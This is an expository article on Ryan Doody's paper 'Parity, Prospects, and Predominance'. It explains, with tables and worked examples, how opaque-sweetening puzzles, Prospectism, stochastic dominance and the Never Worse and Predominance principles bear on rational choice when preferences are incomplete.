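# Ryan Doody's "Parity, Prospects, and Predominance": choosing between risks whose outcomes are on a par

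## The puzzle of two boxes and Hare's answer to it

*Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* (2019) is a paper by the philosopher Ryan Doody about choosing between gambles when you neither rank their possible prizes nor regard those prizes as equally good. In decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational, the standard rule is to maximise expected utility. You give each possible outcome a utility, a number representing how much you want it. For each option, you multiply each outcome's utility by its probability and add up the results, then choose the option with the highest total. The rule works only for people with complete preferences, meaning that for any two outcomes, they prefer one to the other or are indifferent. Doody asks what rationality requires of everyone else. Much of his paper criticises one answer, Prospectism, which the philosopher Caspar Hare developed and cautiously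 favours.

### Parity and mild sweetening

Suppose someone offers you a choice between two all-expenses-paid holidays, a ski holiday in the Alps (A) and a beach holiday (B), and after weighing the pros and cons you prefer neither. To test whether you are indifferent, we can add a dollar to the ski holiday and call the result A+. If you were indifferent between A and B, you would prefer A+ to B. Many people would not, even though they prefer A+ to A. Nor would they prefer B+, the beach holiday with a dollar added, to A.

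Such a small improvement is a mild sweetening. If you were indifferent between the two holidays, it would make you prefer the improved one, but it may not change the attitude you actually have towards them. Schoenfield (2014), in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, illustrates the contrast with examples in the style of the philosopher Ruth Chang. Four quarters and a dollar bill are equal in value, so adding a penny to either side makes that side better. A cup of tea may taste neither better nor worse than a cup of coffee, and this can still be true after you add a little sugar to the tea to improve it.

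If you have this attitude to the two holidays, your preferences are incomplete, and in Doody's phrase you regard A and B as on a par. Other authors call this a preferential gap. Doody borrows the word "parity" from Chang, but he explains in *Hard Choices Made Harder* that he uses it for a psychological attitude of the person choosing, whereas Chang uses it for a fourth relation between the values of things, alongside better, worse and equally good.

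Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, observes that this attitude can amount to "tortured ambivalence" but also turns up in trivial choices. Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2014), in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, imagine someone torn between bowling and a picnic who learns that the tram fare to the picnic has gone up by ten cents. They see no strong grounds for calling her irrational if she is still torn. They add that completeness would demand consistent preferences over infinitely many possible outcomes, which a finite mind could hardly hold. Not everyone agrees that a rational person can have gaps in her preferences, and the puzzle below arises only for those who accept that she can.

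Parity causes little trouble when you know what each option will bring. Doody thinks you may take either holiday, and few who accept parity would object. The difficulty begins when you do not know which holiday you are choosing.

### Vacation Boxes

Hare devised the puzzle, and Doody's version, called Vacation Boxes, uses holidays. Someone tosses a fair coin out of your sight. If it lands heads, she puts a voucher for the ski holiday in the Larger box and a voucher for the beach holiday in the Regular box. If it lands tails, she puts them the other way round. You cannot see into either box. She then adds a dollar to the Larger box, tells you so, and invites you to take one box home.

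| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Larger box | A + $1 | B + $1 |
| Regular box | B | A |

Each column is a state, a way the world might be. It is clearly rational to take the Larger box. The puzzle is whether it would also be rational to take the Regular one.

Expected utility theory gives no answer, because no single utility function fits your preferences. Doody shows this by assuming that one does, and that it gives A a utility of r. You prefer neither A to B nor B to A, so B must also have utility r. You prefer A+ to A, so A+ must have a utility above r. But then you would prefer A+ to B, and you don't. The utility function fails because any two real numbers are either equal or one is greater, while you neither prefer one of the two holidays nor value them equally.

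### Prospectism

Hare's proposal keeps the machinery of expected utility and applies it many times over. It has two steps.

The first step is to collect every coherent completion of your preferences, meaning every ranking without gaps that respects the preferences you already have. You prefer A+ to A and B+ to B, so every completion ranks A+ above A and B+ above B. You have no preference between A and B, so some completions rank A above B, some rank B above A, and some rank them equally. Each completion has a utility function that represents it.

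The second step is to work out the expected utility of each option under every one of these functions. If one option has higher expected utility than another under all of them, you ought to prefer it. As Bales and colleagues formulate the view, an option is permissible if and only if at least one completion gives it the highest expected utility. For example, if you could have A+, A or B without risk, you may choose A+ or B, since each has the highest utility in some completion. You may not choose A, because A+ has higher utility in every completion.

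In Vacation Boxes the completions are unanimous. Take any utility function u from the set, whatever it makes of skiing and beaches. The two expected utilities are:

u(Larger) = ½ u(A+) + ½ u(B+)

u(Regular) = ½ u(B) + ½ u(A)

Subtract the second from the first and regroup the terms by holiday:

u(Larger) − u(Regular) = ½ [u(A+) − u(A)] + ½ [u(B+) − u(B)]

Both brackets are positive, because every completion ranks a holiday with a dollar above the same holiday without one. So the Larger box has higher expected utility under u, and since u could have been any function in the set, the same is true under all of them. Prospectism therefore implies that taking the Regular box is irrational.

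We can illustrate the result with numbers by letting a dollar be worth 1 and comparing a completion that favours skiing with one that favours the beach.

| Completion | Larger, heads | Larger, tails | Larger, expected | Regular, heads | Regular, tails | Regular, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 10, B = 4 | 11 | 5 | 8 | 4 | 10 | 7 |
| A = 4, B = 10 | 5 | 11 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 7 |

On both completions, the Larger box averages 8 and the Regular box 7. The skier's ranking puts the Larger box ahead on heads and behind on tails, and the beach-lover's ranking does the reverse. Only the averages are the same, because the difference between the holidays cancels out and leaves the Larger box's extra dollar.

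That cancellation depends on the coin being fair. Bales and colleagues consider a version with a die, in which the Larger box contains A if the die lands six and B otherwise. With the numbers above, the Larger box gets 6 and the Regular box 9 on the skier's ranking, while they get 10 and 5 on the beach-lover's. The two completions rank the boxes differently, so Prospectism permits either box.

They raise this against an analogy that Hare uses to support his view. Suppose a single opaque box contains A or B, depending on a coin toss, and you can take the box with or without a dollar. Plainly you should take the dollar. These two options have the same prospects as the Larger and Regular boxes, where an option's prospects are the probabilities of its possible outcomes, regardless of which state yields which. So if prospects alone determine what you may do, you must take the Larger box too. Bales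 and colleagues reply that the dollar in the one-box game would be just as clearly worth taking if a die had decided the contents, because you get the same holiday whether or not you take it. This does not refute Prospectism, but it suggests that something other than prospects explains why the one-box game seems so easy.

Prospectism is one of many similar theories, however. Doody's list runs from the work of the statistician I. J. Good in the 1950s to recent work by economists, among whom he calls views of this general kind "nearly the only game in town". All the theories he lists recommend the Larger box.

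### Stochastic dominance

The principle of stochastic dominance leads to the same verdict without any completions. One gamble stochastically dominates another if, for every outcome X that either might yield, the first is at least as likely as the second to give you something you like at least as much as X, and for some X it is more likely to do so. Under the principle, you ought to prefer the gamble that dominates.

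Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, illustrate the principle with money. One gamble pays $4 on heads and $2 on tails, and another pays $1 on heads and $3 on tails. The second pays more on tails, but anyone who wants money should choose the first, because it gives the same chances of larger sums. The idea behind the principle is that only the outcomes and their probabilities matter, not which side of the coin delivers which prize.

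In Vacation Boxes the comparison runs as follows.

| Chance of something you like at least as much as | Larger box | Regular box |
|---|---|---|
| A | ½ | ½ |
| B | ½ | ½ |
| A + $1 | ½ | 0 |
| B + $1 | ½ | 0 |

The Larger box is never behind and is ahead twice, so it stochastically dominates the Regular box. Ralf Bader, in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2018), argues that you should compare gambles in this way even when you cannot compare some of their outcomes, and so that you should take the Larger box. ("Opaque sweetening" is the usual name for puzzles of this type.)

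A critic can reply that the money example involved complete preferences and that parity makes a difference. Francis and Gustafsson try to answer this objection with an argument that starts from cases without parity. You are coin-flip indifferent between X and Y if you do not mind whether you get X on heads and Y on tails or the reverse. They assume that you are coin-flip indifferent whenever X is at least as good as Y in every respect you care about. They then use four gambles on three equally likely states to show that the relation carries over from one pair to the next.

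| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | X | Z | Y |
| Gamble 2 | Y | Z | X |
| Gamble 3 | Z | Y | X |
| Gamble 4 | Z | X | Y |

Suppose you are coin-flip indifferent between X and Y, and between Y and Z. Gambles 1 and 2 differ only in that X and Y are swapped. The Sure-Thing Principle tells you to ignore states where two gambles give the same outcome, so you should be indifferent between gambles 1 and 2. Swapping Y and Z in gamble 2 gives gamble 3, and swapping X and Y in gamble 3 gives gamble 4, so you should be indifferent among all four. Gambles 1 and 4 differ only in that X and Z are swapped, so you must be coin-flip indifferent between X and Z.

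Let X be the ski holiday, Z the beach holiday, and Y something worse than both in every respect, such as a week of food poisoning. You are coin-flip indifferent between each holiday and the food poisoning, and hence between the two holidays. So without the dollar, you should be indifferent between the boxes. Adding the dollar improves the Larger box in every state, so by transitivity you should prefer it to the Regular box.

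This argument is strong because people readily accept its assumptions when parity is not at issue. Someone who thinks it permissible to take the Regular box has to give up one of them. The natural claim to dispute is that you should be indifferent between the boxes before the dollar is added. As Doody notes, a person who cares how the options compare in the actual world will say that you should regard the two boxes as on a par, since you know that their contents are on a par however the coin landed. That position is coherent, but she still has to explain which earlier step fails.

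### The argument from reasons

Hare also gives a non-technical argument. You know that you will get a dollar if you take the Larger box, which counts in favour of taking it rather than the Regular one, and you know of nothing that counts in favour of the reverse. It is irrational to do what you have no reason to do when you have a reason to do something else. So rationality requires you to take the Larger box.

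Doody asks you to imagine having to explain your choice afterwards. If you took the Larger box, you can mention the dollar. If you took the Regular box, you cannot say that you did it for the chance of skiing, or because you knew your prize would be no worse than the other one, since both reasons apply equally to the Larger box. You could say that you wanted a prize from a regular-sized box, but you care about holidays, not packaging. Some facts would favour the Regular box, such as the warm sea if it contains the beach holiday, but you cannot cite them because you do not know what is inside.

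Critics have attacked the way the argument counts reasons. Schoenfield points out that the count depends on how you describe the reasons. "I might get the beach holiday" applies to both boxes, but "I would get whichever holiday is in the Regular box" applies to only one. Doody's remark about packaging weakens this objection, since the second description adds nothing you care about unless you know which holiday it refers to.

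Bales and colleagues give a more damaging example. Your house has burned down, and a charity gives you a voucher for either a suit shop (A) or a casual clothes shop (B). A coin flip decides which voucher goes in which of two boxes. The charity adds a dollar to the right-hand box. If the coin landed heads, it also puts a suit (S) in each box.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Right box | A + suit + $1 | B + $1 |
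| Left box | B + suit | A |

You very strongly prefer a suit together with casual clothes to anything that includes the suit-shop voucher. You should take the left box, because it gives you an even chance of getting the suit and casual clothes together. But Hare's method counts the goods one at a time. Counted that way, each box offers the same chance of A, the same chance of B and the same chance of a suit, and only the right box has the dollar, so his method wrongly favors the right box.

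So you cannot always split outcomes into parts and count each part as a separate reason. The example does not count against Prospectism itself, which assigns utilities to whole outcomes. It also differs from Vacation Boxes because the suit is worth far more alongside casual clothes, whereas a dollar is worth about the same on a ski vacation as on a beach vacation.

Francis and Gustafsson give a version of the argument that keeps track of whole outcomes. Suppose the prizes are careers, with law better paid and poetry more fulfilling. One gamble makes you a lawyer on heads and a poet on tails. The other, sweetened gamble makes you a poet on heads and a lawyer on tails, with an extra dollar of salary either way. The two gambles are equally good in fulfilment, because each is ahead by the same amount in one state. But if lawyers earn d dollars more than poets, the plain gamble pays d − 1 more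 on heads, while the sweetened gamble pays d + 1 more on tails. So every consideration you care about is either balanced or favours the sweetened gamble. This reasoning assumes that you can assess pay and fulfilment separately, which seems fair in a case like this one.

### The thought on the other side

Hare calls the puzzle "a fork in the road" for decision theorists, and he works out a rival theory for the other branch. The arguments for the Larger box all compare whole rows of the table, but you can also compare the boxes one column at a time.

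If the coin landed heads, the Larger box contains the ski holiday and a dollar, and the Regular box contains the beach holiday. If it landed tails, the Larger box contains the beach holiday and a dollar, and the Regular box contains the ski holiday. Either way, you do not prefer what is in the Larger box to what is in the Regular one, and you know this without looking. If you knew what was in each box, you would feel free to take either. It is hard to see why you should be less free without knowing, since you can predict what your attitude would be. People who find this argument persuasive usually rest it on the Never Worse Principle, a general rule that you may take an option if, in every state, you do not prefer any alternative's outcome to its outcome.

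## Is an option that is never worse always permissible?

The Never Worse Principle resembles the dominance principles of ordinary decision theory, which also compare options one state at a time. But decision theorists usually state those principles for people with complete preferences, and parity makes some of the terms in them unclear. *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* therefore distinguishes five relations that can hold between two options.

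### Five relations between options

Each example in the table lists what an option yields on heads and then on tails. A+ and B+ are again the holidays with a dollar added.

| Relation of X to Y | Definition | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| X strictly dominates Y | In every state you prefer X's outcome | A+, B+ | A, B |
| X weakly dominates Y | In every state you prefer X's outcome or are indifferent, and in some state you prefer it | A+, B | A, B |
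| X predominates over Y | In no state do you prefer Y's outcome, and in some state you prefer X's | A+, A+ | A, B |
| X is at least as good as Y | In every state you prefer X's outcome or are indifferent | A, B | A, B |
| X is never worse than Y | In no state do you prefer Y's outcome | B, A | A+, B+ |

Strict dominance entails the other four relations, and weak dominance entails the three below it. An option that predominates over another, or is at least as good as it, is also never worse than it. But an option can predominate over another without being at least as good. In the third example, X gives you A+ on tails and Y gives you B, and you are not indifferent between those. Two identical options are at least as good as each other, but neither predominates.

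If your preferences are complete, then whenever you do not prefer Y's outcome, you either prefer X's or are indifferent. "Never worse" therefore means the same as "at least as good", and "predominates" means the same as "weakly dominates". The terms in each pair differ in meaning when outcomes can be on a par, because you can then lack a preference between two outcomes without being indifferent between them.

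State-by-state reasoning goes wrong if your choice affects which state obtains. Bales and colleagues imagine someone who hears an air-raid siren and reasons that she will either die in the raid or survive, and that either way she would rather not spend time in an uncomfortable shelter. She ignores the siren, overlooking that sheltering would make her less likely to die. Bales and colleagues therefore consider only states whose probabilities do not depend on what you choose. Doody thinks it is enough that your choice does not causally influence the state, but he follows their restriction for the time being. In Vacation Boxes, the coin has already landed and your choice gives you no evidence about how it landed, so the case meets both conditions.

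### The principle and its rivals

The Never Worse Principle permits any option that is never worse than any alternative. The last row of the table is Vacation Boxes, with the Regular box as X. Neither box is ever worse than the other, so the principle permits you to take either. Prospectism implies that you may not take the Regular box, so at least one of the two views is false.

Bales and colleagues call the principle Competitiveness. Francis and Gustafsson discuss a version about preference, Statewise Maximality, under which you need not prefer one gamble to another if there is no state in which you prefer its outcome. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, state a version about which gambles are better, and they regard its conflict with stochastic dominance as a strong argument against it. They point out that stochastic dominance holds in expected utility theory and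 in several rival theories that allow for other attitudes to risk. Anyone who wants to use the Never Worse Principle against Prospectism therefore has to give an independent reason to believe the principle.

### The analogy with weak dominance

Bales and colleagues find such a reason in the third example in the table. One option gives you the ski holiday and a dollar however the coin lands. The other gives you the ski holiday without the dollar on heads and the beach holiday on tails. It seems to them that you should take the first option, but weak dominance does not apply, because the outcomes on tails are on a par. They suggest replacing "at least as good" in the weak dominance principle with "not worse", which gives a stronger principle, Strong Competitiveness. They see Competitiveness as the simpler and more compelling idea beneath it. Doody rejects Strong Competitiveness and replies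 that, despite their names, neither principle entails the other, so the truth of Strong Competitiveness would not establish Competitiveness.

Doody then looks for a better version of the analogy. The Always As Good Principle says that an option is permissible if it is at least as good as every alternative. Nobody in this debate disputes it, and for people with complete preferences it is equivalent to the Never Worse Principle. The question is whether the reasons for accepting it still apply when some outcomes are on a par.

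An option that is at least as good as all its alternatives is permissible. If none of them is at least as good as it, the option weakly dominates them all, and you ought to take it. If one of them is also at least as good as it, you are indifferent between their outcomes in every state. The two options then give you the same utility whatever happens, so nothing you care about could make only one of them permissible.

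Now suppose only that the option is never worse than its alternatives. If each alternative is worse than it in some state, the option predominates over them all, and Doody finds it plausible that you may take it. But if some alternative is also never worse than the option, the two may be on a par in every state, as the two boxes are. You are not indifferent between their outcomes, so you cannot treat the options as interchangeable. Perhaps you should choose between them by their prospects, as Prospectism says.

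This reply leaves open whether the Never Worse Principle is true. But it shows that we cannot defend the principle by appealing to weak dominance, because that argument fails in exactly the cases where the two sides disagree.

### What you know about the values of your options

Schoenfield argues that we care about valuable outcomes, and calculate expected value only because we often do not know which option will produce them. If a doctor knows that spinach is no healthier for you than kale, it would be strange for her to insist on spinach for the sake of your health. Likewise, Schoenfield says that a theory has an "expected-value fetish" if it requires you to choose an option you know will bring no greater value than the alternative.

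Schoenfield's main example is a choice between two charities whose outcomes are on a par. One charity's office is to the east and the other's is to the west, but you have forgotten which is which. You then notice a man with a heavy suitcase walking east, whom you could give a lift. Every completion of the values gives driving east the higher expected value. But you know that driving east will not lead to a better outcome, because helping the traveller is too small a benefit to break the parity between the charities. She concludes that you may drive either way. She grants that many people feel you should help him, but suggests driving west might reveal a character flaw without being impermissible.

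Doody turns her idea into a principle he calls Known Value-Relations. It has two clauses:

- If you know that an option is actually more valuable than every alternative, you must take it.
- If you know that no alternative is actually more valuable than an option, you may take it.

The Never Worse Principle follows from the second clause. If an option is never worse than any alternative, you know that no alternative is actually more valuable, even if you do not know which state you are in.

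Doody has two replies. The first is that evidential decision theory, a well-known form of expected utility theory, already violates Known Value-Relations. In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box contains a thousand dollars and an opaque box contains either a million dollars or nothing. You can take both boxes or only the opaque one. An extremely reliable predictor put the million in the opaque box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. Whatever she did, taking both boxes gets you a thousand dollars more, so you know it is the more valuable option. But evidential decision theory weighs each outcome by its probability given that you choose the option. Taking only the opaque box is strong evidence that it contains the million, so under this theory you should take only that box. Doody thinks evidential decision theory is mistaken, but he uses it to argue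 that Schoenfield cannot treat the principle as something that any expected utility theory must satisfy.

This reply is limited. Evidential decision theory departs from the principle only because your choice is evidence about what the predictor did. In Vacation Boxes, your choice of box isn't evidence about the coin. When preferences are complete and the states are independent of your choice, evidential decision theory agrees with causal decision theory and satisfies both clauses. Schoenfield could restrict the principle to cases where the states are independent of your choice, and it would still permit you to take the Regular box.

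Doody's other reply does not depend on Newcomb's problem. Hare's argument from reasons assumes that rationality is about doing what you have most reason to do. If so, knowing that an option is not worse matters only because of the reasons this gives you, and those depend on why the option is not worse. If you know that it is better, you have a reason to take it. If you know that it is exactly as good, you cannot have more reason to take the other. But if you know only that the two are on a par, you may still have a reason to take one and none to take the other. In Vacation Boxes, the dollar is a reason to take the Larger box, and nothing you know is a reason to take the Regular box instead.

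A Prospectist can therefore reject Known Value-Relations and accept a weaker principle, Weak Link. It says that you may take an option if you know that no alternative is actually more valuable and you have some reason to take it. The reason must favour the option over its alternatives, so the chance of a ski holiday does not count, because both boxes offer it. Weak Link neither implies that you may take the Regular box nor supports the Never Worse Principle, but it preserves much of Schoenfield's thought that what you know about the actual values should constrain your choice.

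### Can you defer to your better-informed self?

A defender of the principle can also argue again that you would have no preference if you looked inside the boxes, so you need not have one now.

Francis and Gustafsson answer that knowing you would have an attitude with full information does not always mean you should adopt it now. Suppose you will receive A whatever you do, and you can choose whether to get an extra dollar if a coin lands heads or if it lands tails. You should be indifferent between the two options before you see the coin, even though you know you would prefer the winning one once you saw it. Similarly, if you can bet on heads, bet on tails or decline to bet, it can be rational to decline while knowing that you would prefer one of the bets if you had full information.

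In *Hard Choices Made Harder*, Doody describes a narrower rule that defenders can adopt. Under this rule, if you know that one option's actual outcome is better, you should prefer that option. If you know that you are indifferent between the actual outcomes, you should be indifferent between the options, and if you know that the outcomes are on a par, you should regard the options as on a par. Neither the dollar example nor the betting example refutes this rule. In the first, you know that you are not indifferent between the outcomes, but you do not know which you would prefer. In the second, you do not know which bet would win.

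Francis and Gustafsson give a harder case for the defender, in which a job offer comes with a choice of two packages. The plain package gives you $160,000 a year and 35 days of holiday. The mystery package gives you $100,000 and 55 days on heads, or $200,000 and 5 days on tails. You might have no preference between the plain package and either outcome of the mystery package. The mystery package is then never worse, so the principle permits you to take it. But on average it gives you only $150,000 and 30 days. If each extra dollar is worth as much to you as the last, and so is each extra day off, the plain package is better on average in both respects, and it is hard to see why you would take the gamble.

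The same case counts against Negative Dominance, a weaker principle that Tarsney and colleagues find more plausible. According to this principle, one gamble can be better than another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second. Negative Dominance does not conflict with stochastic dominance in Vacation Boxes, because the Larger box might contain A+ and the Regular box might contain A. But no possible outcome of the plain package is better than any possible outcome of the mystery package, so someone who prefers the plain package has to reject Negative Dominance as well.

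### The conflict with transitivity

Doody (2019) argues in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* that any plausible theory for people with incomplete preferences must violate transitivity if it obeys the Never Worse Principle. A simple way to show a conflict is to assume Neutrality, on which you should be indifferent between two options that give the same outcomes with the same probabilities. Without the dollar, the two boxes give the same outcomes with the same probabilities, so once the dollar is added you should prefer the Larger box, contrary to the Never Worse Principle. But defenders of the Never Worse Principle have no reason to accept Neutrality, since they think it matters which outcomes occur together in the same state.

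Doody's argument replaces Neutrality with a premise he calls Orthogonal Equipoise. It applies only when, in every state, the outcomes of two options X and Y are not on a par. You should then be indifferent between the options if, for every completion u of your preferences, the chances of doing better with X balance the chances of doing better with Y:

Σ P(S) × [u(X in S) − u(Y in S)], over states where you prefer X's outcome

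= Σ P(S) × [u(Y in S) − u(X in S)], over states where you prefer Y's outcome

Here P(S) is the probability of state S. The premise involves comparing outcomes only within the same state, so someone who objects to comparing an outcome under heads with one under tails may still accept it.

Suppose you are facing a button marked "A", and someone has tossed a fair coin.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
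| Push "A" | A | nothing |
| Don't push | nothing | A |

You prefer A to nothing, and pushing is as much better on heads as it is worse on tails. Orthogonal Equipoise therefore implies that you should be indifferent between pushing and not pushing. A second button, marked "B", works the other way round.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Push "B" | nothing | B |
| Don't push | B | nothing |

You should be indifferent about this button too. Now suppose that both buttons are in front of you and depend on the same coin.

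| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Push both | A | B |
| Push only "A" | A and B | nothing |
| Push neither | B | A |

The argument assumes that you value the prizes independently, so that winning one holiday does not change how much you want the other. If that is not true of holidays, Doody invites you to substitute other prizes. The argument has four steps.

1. Compare pushing both with pushing only "A". On heads, pushing only "A" gives you an extra B, and on tails pushing both gives you B instead of nothing. These gains are equal and equally likely, so by Orthogonal Equipoise you should be indifferent.
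2. Compare pushing only "A" with pushing neither. On heads, pushing only "A" gives you an extra A, and on tails pushing neither gives you A instead of nothing. By Orthogonal Equipoise you should again be indifferent.
3. Transitivity of Indifference says that if you are indifferent between X and Y and between Y and Z, you should be indifferent between X and Z. So you should be indifferent between pushing both and pushing neither.
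4. Add a dollar to whatever you get by pushing both. The Strict Dominance Principle says that you should prefer this sweetened option to pushing both without the dollar. Sensitivity to Sweetening says that if you prefer X to Y and are indifferent between Y and Z, you should prefer X to Z. So you should prefer the sweetened option to pushing neither.

The sweetened option gives you A+ on heads and B+ on tails, like the Larger box. Pushing neither gives you B on heads and A on tails, like the Regular box. The Never Worse Principle implies that you need not prefer the Larger box, but the other premises imply that you must.

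The completions used earlier show how parity stops mattering. If A is worth 10 and B is worth 4, pushing both gives you 10 or 4, pushing only "A" gives you 14 or 0, and pushing neither gives you 4 or 10. Each option averages 7, and still does if you swap the values of A and B. You don't have to compare skiing with the beach in either of the first two steps.

Francis and Gustafsson's coin-flip argument, set out earlier, has the same conclusion. Its premises are transitivity, the Sure-Thing Principle and the claim that you are coin-flip indifferent whenever one outcome is at least as good as the other in every respect you care about.

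### What a defender can deny

A defender could reject the last of these assumptions, but Francis and Gustafsson argue that doing so would mean giving up almost all reasoning from chances. The assumption covers only outcomes without parity, and if it failed for one pair of outcomes, it would fail for others too. If you did not care how the coin distributed X and Y but did care how it distributed X and Z, you would also have to care how it distributed Y and Z.

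Rejecting the Sure-Thing Principle looks more promising. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) develops a consistent theory of incomplete preferences that satisfies Negative Dominance and weakens Independence. Independence is a related axiom under which mixing two gambles with the same third gamble should not change your preference between them. The theory gives the defender a precedent for weakening such axioms, but it does not show that the Never Worse Principle can survive in the same way, because that principle is stronger than Negative Dominance. Dropping the Sure-Thing Principle also does not answer the two-button argument, which does not use it as a premise.

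Both arguments use transitivity, and in *Hard Choices Made Harder* Doody advises defenders of the Never Worse Principle to reject transitivity. The button case suggests a reason to do so. The choice between pushing both buttons and pushing only "A" depends on the value of the beach holiday, which you gain if the coin lands one way and lose if it lands the other. The choice between pushing only "A" and pushing neither depends in the same way on the value of the ski holiday. But the choice between pushing both and pushing neither is a choice between skiing and the beach, however the coin lands. If your attitude to two options should reflect how their outcomes compare in the actual world, you can be indifferent when only one holiday is at stake and still regard the options as on a par when you must choose between the two holidays.

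*Doing your best (while making do with less)* (Doody 2016) develops this outlook into a general view of rationality, on which you should align your preferences with your best estimates of how the actual values of your options compare. Doody concludes that rational preferences can be non-transitive but not cyclic, so you may not prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

Francis and Gustafsson concede that transitivity may be less compelling once you allow gaps in preferences, but they still find it more compelling than Statewise Maximality. Giving up transitivity can also expose you to money pumps, series of trades that leave you worse off than you needed to be. The defender's position is not arbitrary, because the state-by-state outlook explains why indifference might fail to carry over from one pair of options to the next. But the defender must give up a widely supported principle for one that,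 by Doody's own assessment, still lacks a satisfactory argument.

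## The Principle of Predominance and the case for it

The Never Worse Principle permits you to take the Regular box even though nothing you know favours it, and Prospectists can object to the principle for that reason. *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* therefore turns to a case in which one option is never worse than the other and is also likely to be better.

### Pay or Roll

The boxes are as before, with a dollar added to the Larger one. You can now either pay a small fee, say 10 cents, for the Larger box (L−), or let a fair six-sided die choose for you (M, for "mixed"). If the die shows 1, M gives you the Regular box. Otherwise, M gives you the Larger box for free.

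| | Heads, die shows 1 | Heads, die shows 2–6 | Tails, die shows 1 | Tails, die shows 2–6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 |
| L− | A + $0.90 | A + $0.90 | B + $0.90 | B + $0.90 |
| M | B | A + $1 | A | B + $1 |

If the die shows 2 or more, both options give you the same holiday and M leaves you 10 cents richer. If it shows 1, M gives you the other holiday and no money, which you regard as on a par with what L− would have given you. So M is never worse than L− and has a 5/6 probability of being better.

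Prospectism nevertheless requires you to pay. Each option gives you an even chance of each holiday, since with M the chance of skiing is 5/12 + 1/12. Take any completion of your preferences, with utility function u, and count a dollar as 1:

u(L−) = ½ u(A) + ½ u(B) + 0.90

u(M) = ½ u(A) + ½ u(B) + 5/6

L− comes out ahead by about 0.07 however the completion ranks the holidays. It stays ahead for any fee below a sixth of a dollar. Doody's figures meet this condition, since you have 85 cents left after the fee, which is more than five-sixths of a dollar.

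The calculation assumes that each extra cent is worth as much to you as the last, and that money is worth the same on either holiday. It also assumes that you care about the prizes and not how you get them, and that you are at most slightly fond of risk. If you like risk more than that, a smaller fee will usually restore the result. No fee is small enough to do so for someone who would avoid sure things at any cost, but Doody thinks that this attitude is arguably irrational and that it does little to help Prospectists.

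### The principle

Doody proposes that an option is rationally permissible if it predominates over every alternative, and calls this the Principle of Predominance. M predominates over L−, so the principle permits you to choose M, though it doesn't require you to. Prospectism forbids choosing M, so it is incompatible with the principle.

The Never Worse Principle entails the Principle of Predominance, but not vice versa. In Vacation Boxes, neither box predominates over the other, so you can accept Predominance and still think you must take the Larger box. Tarsney and colleagues count Doody among the "deferentialists", who accept the state-by-state principle he calls Never Worse, but his case against Prospectism requires only the weaker Principle of Predominance.

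Some of the arguments for the Larger box also do not extend to L−. L− does not stochastically dominate M, because only M gives you a chance of a holiday with a full dollar. Rabinowicz (2022), in *Incommensurability Meets Risk*, defends the Larger box using only the order in which a completion ranks the outcomes. If a completion favours skiing, the order may be A+, A, B+, B. On heads, the Larger box gives you A+ and the Regular box gives you B. On tails, the Regular box gives you the better outcome, but only by the gap between A and B+, which lies inside the gap between A+ and B. Since heads and tails are equally likely, the Larger box has more support. The same holds if the completion favours the beach.

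In Pay or Roll, you have to weigh a large chance of gaining 10 cents against a small chance of losing 90, so you need to know how much the sums are worth to you, not just how they rank. Someone who chooses the Larger box because of stochastic dominance or Rabinowicz's argument can therefore consistently permit M, but prospectists cannot, because they compare expected utilities.

### Reasons to take the roll

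Hare's defence relied on the claim that you have no reason to take the Regular box, which allowed Prospectists to forbid taking it and still accept Weak Link. But you do seem to have some reason to take M, and you know that L− is not actually more valuable, so a Prospectist who forbids taking M must give up Weak Link.

After choosing M, you could explain your choice by saying that you would probably get a dollar, which L− could not give you. A critic may doubt that this favours M, since you would rather have 90 cents for certain than a five-sixths chance of a dollar. Doody thinks that in a choice between one dollar and two, getting a dollar is a reason to choose the first option, though getting two dollars is clearly a stronger reason to choose the second. In the same way, the likely dollar can be a reason to choose M even if the certain 90 cents outweighs it.

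He puts more weight on two reasons that concern how the outcomes compare:

- M will probably give you a better prize than you would have got by choosing L−, while L− cannot give you a better prize than M would have.
- M cannot give you a worse prize than L− would have, while L− might give you a worse prize than M would have.

A Prospectist can either deny that these are reasons or say that the certain 90 cents outweighs them. Doody finds the denial hard to believe, because both considerations sound like sensible defences of choosing M. He then argues that a Prospectist cannot really mean that the 90 cents outweighs them, because Prospectism never gives them any weight.

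### Reasons without weight

To show this, Doody adjusts the money until Prospectism treats the options alike. Given the assumptions above, a five-sixths chance of a dollar is worth 83⅓ cents to you. Let L* be the Larger box with 83⅓ cents instead of its dollar. Let R* be the Regular box with a dollar added unless the die shows 1.

| | Heads, die shows 1 | Heads, die shows 2–6 | Tails, die shows 1 | Tails, die shows 2–6 |
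|---|---|---|---|---|
| L* | A + 83⅓¢ | A + 83⅓¢ | B + 83⅓¢ | B + 83⅓¢ |
| R* | B | B + $1 | A | A + $1 |
| M | B | A + $1 | A | B + $1 |

All three options have the same expected utility under every completion, so Prospectism permits you to choose either option from any pair. On Hare's view of rationality, your reasons for choosing L* over R* must then exactly balance your reasons for choosing R* over L*, and the same holds for L* and M.

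R* and M have the same prospects, so any reason their prospects give you to choose R* over L* is also a reason to choose M over L*. But M predominates over L*, and R* does not, since its outcome is on a par with that of L* in every state. So you have the two further reasons to choose M over L*. If your other reasons were exactly balanced, these two should decide in favor of M, but under Prospectism they never do. Doody concludes that Prospectists must give these considerations no weight, and so must deny that they are reasons at all.

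This argument assumes that reasons add up. If they can interact in more complicated ways, as Schoenfield and Bales and colleagues say in criticising Hare, an extra reason need not settle the choice. But a Prospectist who relies on Hare's argument can't easily say this, because that argument also weighs the reasons on one side against those on the other. She would do better to deny that the two considerations are additional reasons.

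### Features and overall rankings

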